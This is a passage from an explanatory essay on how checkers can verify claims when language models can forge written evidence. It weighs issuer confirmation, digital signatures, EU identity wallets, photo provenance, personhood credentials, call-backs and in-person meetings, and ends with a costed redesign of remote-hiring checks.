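Detection can also help find networks of false accounts run by one operator. Dycke and colleagues consider whole-document detection suitable for bot networks, where one can reasonably assume that a machine wrote everything. But the strongest evidence often comes from how the accounts behave. A platform can compare when they registered, when they post and which devices or connections they use, and rewording the messages doesn't change any of these. The letting agent who uncovered a ring of false tenants noticed shared referees and email formats rather than suspicious prose.

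Matching post times need careful interpretation because real people react to the same events. Suppose 1,000 independent accounts each post once a day. If they chose their minutes at random, two of them would almost never post in the same minute on five days out of ten. But if news and daily routines give each pair a 1 in 20 chance of matching on any day, about 32 of the 499,500 pairs will match that often by coincidence. A group of forty accounts that repeatedly match each other and also registered on the same afternoon is much harder to explain innocently.

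Even then, the accounts may belong to real people. Members of a trade union might all respond to one email within minutes, and students in one building may share an internet connection. An agency should therefore confirm a sample of the names before it discards their comments.

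## What to ask for instead of more written evidence

Checkers who use detectors are still relying on written evidence. It is usually better to ask for something a language model can't supply by writing, such as confirmation from the organization that holds a record, or an appearance in person. These replacements also fail, though in different ways, and most of them require honest people to give up some time or privacy.

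### Claims that carry their own test

Some claims come with a test that anyone can run. If a researcher reports that a file makes curl crash, the maintainers can give curl the file and see whether it crashes. They have to run the test themselves, because a forger can invent its output, as the sender of one of curl's 2025 reports did. They should also use a computer with nothing valuable on it, since a stranger's file may be an attack.

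A forger can pass this test only with a real crash. A crash can take days to find but minutes to check, and a longer report changes neither time. The Hashcash puzzle is likewise slower to solve than to check.

The test shows whether curl crashes, but a maintainer still has to judge whether the crash is a vulnerability. The mistake may be in the test program itself, or an attacker may have no way to cause the crash. Requiring a working test also turns away people who can spot a flaw but can't write a program to trigger it.

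Mathematicians can ask for a stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules. Readers don't have to trust the author or follow the argument, but they do have to read the statement and its definitions. If a faulty definition of "prime number" excludes every number, any claim that begins "for every prime" is automatically true, and the program will accept a proof of it.

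Simpler tests of this kind are common. Before a certificate authority vouches for a website, it can ask the applicant to publish a random code there. A payment company can check a bank account by sending two small deposits and asking for the amounts. If each is between 1 and 99 cents, a random guess at both has a 1 in 9,801 chance of being right. These tests show only that the person controls the site or account now, so a hijacker passes them as easily as the owner.

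Most claims have no such test. No program can establish that a restaurant served bad fish.

### Asking the issuer

If a claim depends on a record, the checker can ask whoever issued the record to confirm it. Issuer confirmation takes three steps: finding the issuer's contact details without the applicant's help, asking about specific facts, and making sure the record belongs to the person presenting it.

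Some issuers have automated this. In Britain, many foreign workers prove their right to work by giving an employer a nine-character code. The employer enters the code and the worker's date of birth on a government website and sees the worker's status and photograph. American and British universities confirm degrees through central services. Elsewhere the checker may have to write to a registry and wait weeks.

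A forger now has to bribe someone at the issuer, break into its records or, most easily, lead the checker to a false issuer. Fake universities have set up their own accreditation bodies, so an employer should first look the university up on the national regulator's list.

A forger can also steal the identity of someone whose records are real, which is how KnowBe4's false employee passed a background check. E-Verify, the US government's system for checking the right to work, has the same weakness because it compares an employee's details with official records, which a stolen identity matches. The photograph on the British site helps if the employer compares it with the worker.

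Asking an issuer to confirm a claim also gives the issuer information about the applicant. A university that answers every employer directly could learn where its graduates are applying for work, and a call to a current employer can get an applicant fired. Refugees may have degrees from universities that no longer exist, so a checker should treat silence from an issuer as a missing answer, not as a sign of fraud.

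### Digital signatures

With a digital signature, an issuer can in effect confirm in advance that it issued a document. The issuer keeps a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software reduces the document to a number called a hash and combines it with the private key to make the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits the document.

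Here is a toy example using RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes. The issuer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. If the document's fingerprint is 4, the issuer raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. The checker raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the fingerprint. If someone edits the document and its fingerprint becomes 5, the checker still gets 4 from the signature, so the two no longer match.

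Anyone who factors 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret number, 7. Real RSA keys use a number with more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to factor one that large.

To forge a digitally signed document, someone usually has to steal the issuer's private key or get the issuer to sign something false. A thief with a university's key can make any number of diplomas that pass the check, until the university cancels the key and checkers notice. A bribed clerk who adds a name to the graduate register can produce a validly signed diploma for someone who never attended. Unless the key was stolen, the signature proves who issued the diploma and that nobody has changed it since, but whether the diploma is true still depends on the university's records.

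Forgers can also sign with their own key and claim it belongs to the university, so the checker needs a trustworthy list of issuers' public keys. Maintaining that list is much of the work in any large scheme.

**Revealing one fact.** A signed identity card would normally reveal everything on it. A newer type of credential lets the holder show a shop that they are over 18 and nothing else:

1. The issuer writes each fact on a separate line, including "over 18", and adds a long random number to each.
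2. The issuer takes a fingerprint of every line and signs the list of fingerprints.
3. The holder's phone sends the shop the "over 18" line, its random number and the signed list.
4. The shop's software takes the line's fingerprint and looks for it on the list.

The random numbers stop the shop from guessing the hidden lines. Without them, the shop could try each of the roughly 36,500 possible birth dates in a century until a fingerprint matched.

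The shop still receives the same signed list on each visit, so two shops that compare records can recognise the same customer. The issuer can reduce this risk by supplying the phone with a batch of single-use credentials, but shops could still identify people by pooling their records with the issuer's. Zero-knowledge proofs let the phone prove that it holds a valid signature without showing the signature.

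### Europe's identity wallets

The European Union is building the largest scheme of this kind in the West. Each member state must offer an app that holds signed documents. According to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026), these will include identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. An employer could check a degree in seconds without contacting the university.

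EU countries have until December 24, 2026 to launch a digital wallet, and most will miss the deadline. Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported in mid-September that only three of the 27 had launched one. On December 2, Daily Baltic cited Latvian official Gatis Ozols as saying that practically no country would be ready, partly because the European Commission was still working on certification rules. Both reports could be right if the three early wallets are still waiting for certification. Ozols expects a launch in the first half of 2027, so few employers or landlords can rely on a wallet yet.

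Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make people easier to track, according to Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026). The signed list could allow tracking because it stays the same from shop to shop. In 2024 a group of cryptographers urged the Commission to use methods that prevent this.

The wallet is often better than today's alternative. Many landlords ask for a passport scan, which reveals far more than they need and may sit in an email account for years. Ozols also stresses that the wallet is optional, but that protects people only while landlords and employers still accept alternatives. If most of them stop, someone without a smartphone could find it hard to rent a flat.

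### Has AI weakened digital signatures?

A signature is useless if a forger can work out the private key. AI models made several relevant discoveries in 2026. In July, Anthropic's Claude recovered a private key for HAWK-256, a test version of a proposed signature scheme, in under four hours on one server. SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026) says the discovery did not affect any system in use.

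Claude later found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind ML-DSA, a signature standard meant to withstand quantum computers. The attack would need a quantum computer, and *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the current standard remains secure against it. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run.

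A separate discovery may matter more. On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards, such as ML-DSA. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use.

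The companies have not named those algorithms. BagheeraAltered (2026) points out in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that they also haven't said what an attack would cost or whether it would need a quantum computer. So the public can't tell whether the weaknesses affect any signature scheme in use.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) says that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities whose keys use ECDSA P-256, a widely used signature scheme. Google cites "increased urgency" without mentioning the AI findings. Many identity credentials and signed photographs also use P-256, so anyone buying such a system should ask how quickly the supplier can replace P-256 with another scheme. If someone breaks a scheme, old signatures made with it also stop being reliable evidence, unless an independent timestamp shows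 that they existed before the break.

For now, forgers are much more likely to steal a key or get a false record signed than to break the mathematics.

### Signed histories for photographs and recordings

Provenance is a record of an item's origin and later changes. The main standard for files is C2PA, from a coalition that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. A camera that supports it computes a fingerprint of each photograph, adds details such as the time and the device, and signs them. Editing software can then add a signed entry for each change, so a checker can trace the picture back to the camera.

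To fake a signed photo, a forger has to extract the camera's signing key or get the camera to sign a misleading picture. In 2025 a photographer found that one Nikon model would sign an image from another camera if it was part of a multiple exposure, and Nikon revoked its certificates. An easier method is to display a fake image on a good screen and photograph it. The camera then signs a picture of the screen, with an accurate record of when it was taken.

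The record is also easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't include it, and many platforms remove it when someone uploads a file. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA data to eight platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any indication of its origin. Some companies add an invisible watermark so that software can find the record again, but heavy editing may destroy the watermark.

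Google's Pixel 10 phones and some professional cameras sign their photographs, but most devices in use don't. A missing signature is therefore not evidence of forgery, and a checker who required one would reject most honest photographs. The standard works best when the checker controls how people take the picture. For example, an insurer can ask customers to photograph a damaged car through its own app, which signs each picture at once, so a forger would have to stage the damage or deceive the camera.

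Time and place can also identify someone who filmed a crime or a protest. People can leave those details out, but then the record proves less.

### Proving that someone is one person

An agency that needs to know how many people sent 20,000 comments can't find out from signed photographs, but it could ask each sender for a personhood credential. The credential shows that its holder is one distinct human without revealing which one. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues set out the idea in 2024. The issuer gives each person only one credential, and websites can't use it to track that person across sites.

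In a typical design, the phone holds a secret and combines it with the website's name to make a pseudonym. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on a petition site, so a second signature from that person is obvious. Another site sees an unrelated pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick preferred this arrangement for online communities.

The best-known scheme is World, co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People visit a device called an Orb, which photographs their face and irises to check that they haven't registered before. Since October 2026 its app has been available in more than 150 countries, but EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* notes that the proof of being human still requires an Orb, so people who live far from one can't get it. World said it had verified about 12 million people by the middle of 2025. India's Aadhaar scheme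 has registered more than a billion people with fingerprints and iris scans, but it is an identity system and doesn't keep them anonymous.

A forger can rent credentials from real people. Suppose a petition needs 10,000 false signatures. Phone-verified accounts would cost $2,600, at 26 cents per American phone verification. Renting 10,000 credentials at an assumed $10 each would cost $100,000, and any of the holders might expose the scheme. Credentials would stop most pranksters and small campaigns, but perhaps not an industry with millions of dollars at stake.

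World tries to prevent renting by checking the holder's face again. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes World's new service for Zoom, which compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and the picture on the call. If all three match, a "Human" badge appears beside the person. The badge stays on that Zoom account for 24 hours by default, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses. A shorter period is safer because someone else could get into the account.

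The fake executives on the Arup call would probably not have received a badge. But the badge shows only that someone is a real person showing their own face, so it would not expose a real stranger who claimed to be a new member of the finance team.

Regulators have objected to World for two reasons. Torpey reports that Kenya's High Court and the Philippine privacy commission found people's consent invalid because World had offered them cryptocurrency. A scheme could stop offering it. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner raised an objection that is harder to fix, calling the collection of face and iris images itself "unnecessary and excessive".

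World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, says users don't have to give the company their photographs, and points to its open-source code. The signed copy of the Orb's picture stays on the user's phone. But World now offers to put Orbs in offices, where employees may find a boss's request as hard to refuse as free money. Few employers use the service so far. Two of the first firms to try it, or their cryptocurrency arms, had also bought World's tokens, and World has not named a bank as a customer.

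### Calling back and meeting in person

A call-back needs no new technology. The checker ends the conversation and starts another through a channel that both sides set up before the request arrived, such as a phone number on file. Cloning a voice isn't enough to beat this, because the forger would also have to receive the call.

A forger can defeat a call-back by persuading the telephone company to move the number to another SIM card, or by changing the number on file first. A company should therefore confirm any change of contact details through the old ones, and wait a few days before relying on the new ones. Call-backs also can't stop fraud by a real employee.

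Banks and accounts departments have used call-backs for years because they take little time. Assuming 20 changes to suppliers' bank details a month and five minutes per call, a company would spend less than two hours a month on them. They also involve almost no loss of privacy. Their main limit is that they don't work for strangers, who have no number on file.

A checker can ask a stranger to meet in person. One operator can run a thousand online identities, but needs a thousand people to send each identity to a meeting, and each person risks arrest. The checker can also ask to see a passport. Many passports contain a chip with the holder's photograph, signed by the government that issued it, and an ordinary phone with the right app can read the chip and check the signature. To pass, a forger needs a close lookalike with a genuine passport, or help from inside a passport office.

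Meeting a person confirms that they are present, but they can still lie about everything else. Meetings are also the hardest check for disabled people, carers and anyone who lives far away, and they end anonymity. Even so, some large employers have returned to them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that the company was bringing back at least one in-person interview.

### Which replacement to try first

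A checker can work down this list and stop when the evidence is good enough for the decision:

1. **Test the claim directly.** The result doesn't depend on anyone's honesty.
2. **Ask the issuer, or check its signature.** The checker now depends on the issuer's honesty and on its records.
3. **Use a channel set up earlier.** This shows who is making the claim, but the person could still be wrong or lying.
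4. **Add independent sources.** The checker has to find them and work out who might control them.
5. **Limit the loss if the claim is false.**

In the restaurant story, an editor could first ask whether anyone kept leftovers that a laboratory could test. Few people will have kept any, so the editor can then try the health department, local doctors whose numbers the newspaper already has, and finally other diners. If none of this works, the editor can hold the story to limit the damage.

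Personhood credentials belong with the fourth step because they make it harder for one person to pose as many witnesses, but they don't show that any witness is right.

A lower step can come first when it takes much less time or money. An ordinary question from a colleague doesn't justify writing to a university before answering, and a shop may be better off losing a few $20 refunds to fraud than investigating every request.

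The last step reduces what a forger can gain. Under the earlier formula, if the chance of detection is 0.2, the penalty is 50 and the attempt costs 1, forging is profitable only when the gain is above 13.75. If the penalty is effectively zero, that threshold falls to 1.25. A marketplace can hold a new seller's earnings until buyers have received their goods, and a client can offer a small paid trial first. Deposits and caps on submissions also limit the damage. A landlord has fewer options, because the tenant gets the whole flat on the first day.

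### Redesigning the check on a remote hire

A company hiring a remote programmer might have 200 applicants, shortlist ten, pick three finalists and make one offer. Under the old check, applicants submitted a cover letter, a CV, a take-home test and several documents. A fake applicant could supply nearly all of these with a language model, a stolen identity and someone to answer the phone.

All the times and prices below are assumptions, and staff time costs $50 an hour. The table gives the change from the old check for the whole hiring round.

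| Old item | What it now proves | Replacement | Staff time added | Money added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover letter, from 200 people | Almost nothing | A few factual questions, saving two minutes per applicant | −6 h 40 min | $0 |
| CV, from 200 people | What the applicant claims | The same CV, used as a list of claims to check | None | $0 |
| Take-home test, for ten people | That the applicant, a friend or a model can do the task | A live task with follow-up questions | 5 h | $0 |
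| Scan of a degree certificate, from three people | That the applicant has a picture of one | Confirmation from the university | 30 min | $45 |
| Referees' telephone numbers, from three people | That somebody answers | Calls to two past employers each, on numbers the company finds itself | 3 h | $0 |
| Passport scan and background check, for one person | That a real person of that name has a clean record | A paid visit to compare the face with the passport's chip, then the background check | 2 h | $400 |
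| Delivery address for the laptop, for one person | That somebody there accepts parcels | Handing over the laptop during the visit | None | $0 |
| Full access from the first day | Nothing | Limited access for 13 weeks, with a colleague reviewing the work | 13 h | $0 |
| **Total** | | | **16 h 50 min** | **$445** |

At $50 an hour, the staff time costs about $842, so the new check adds about $1,287 per hire. It might also add a week or two while the company waits for replies. If a false hire would cost $100,000, the check is worthwhile if it prevents at least one false hire for every 78 or so hires, which is a high rate of fraud. But many software teams already review each other's code. Without those 13 hours of review, the added cost falls to about $637 per hire, and the check only has to prevent one false hire in about 157.

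A company that can't justify even that should start with the calls to past employers, which cost $150 for all three finalists. The live task may still be worth the five hours, because it also helps the company choose the best programmer. For a job with access to customers' money or secrets, a false hire could cost far more than $100,000, so the visit is easy to justify.

If one person does the live task and another comes to the office, every check can pass and the company still hires the wrong person. The interviewer from the live task should therefore attend the office visit, ask about the work the applicant did, and join the new employee's first video calls.

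The visit is the hardest part for honest applicants. The company should pay for it, and should make the job offer first so that only the chosen candidate has to travel. Roughly half of Americans have no passport and would need to show something else, such as a driving licence, which is usually easier to forge. Someone who can't travel could meet a notary or an employee who lives nearby. In the United States, employers in good standing with E-Verify may inspect documents over live video, but that is weaker evidence than a meeting. The company should apply the same rules to everyone it hires for the role, because singling out people with foreign names would be unfair and often illegal.

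This check would have made things much harder for the worker who deceived KnowBe4, because he would have needed someone in the United States with a matching face and passport. It would not stop a real American programmer with genuine documents who passes every stage honestly, takes the laptop home and lets somebody overseas do the job. The company would then rely on the limited access, and on colleagues who expect the new programmer to explain the code on an unscheduled call.
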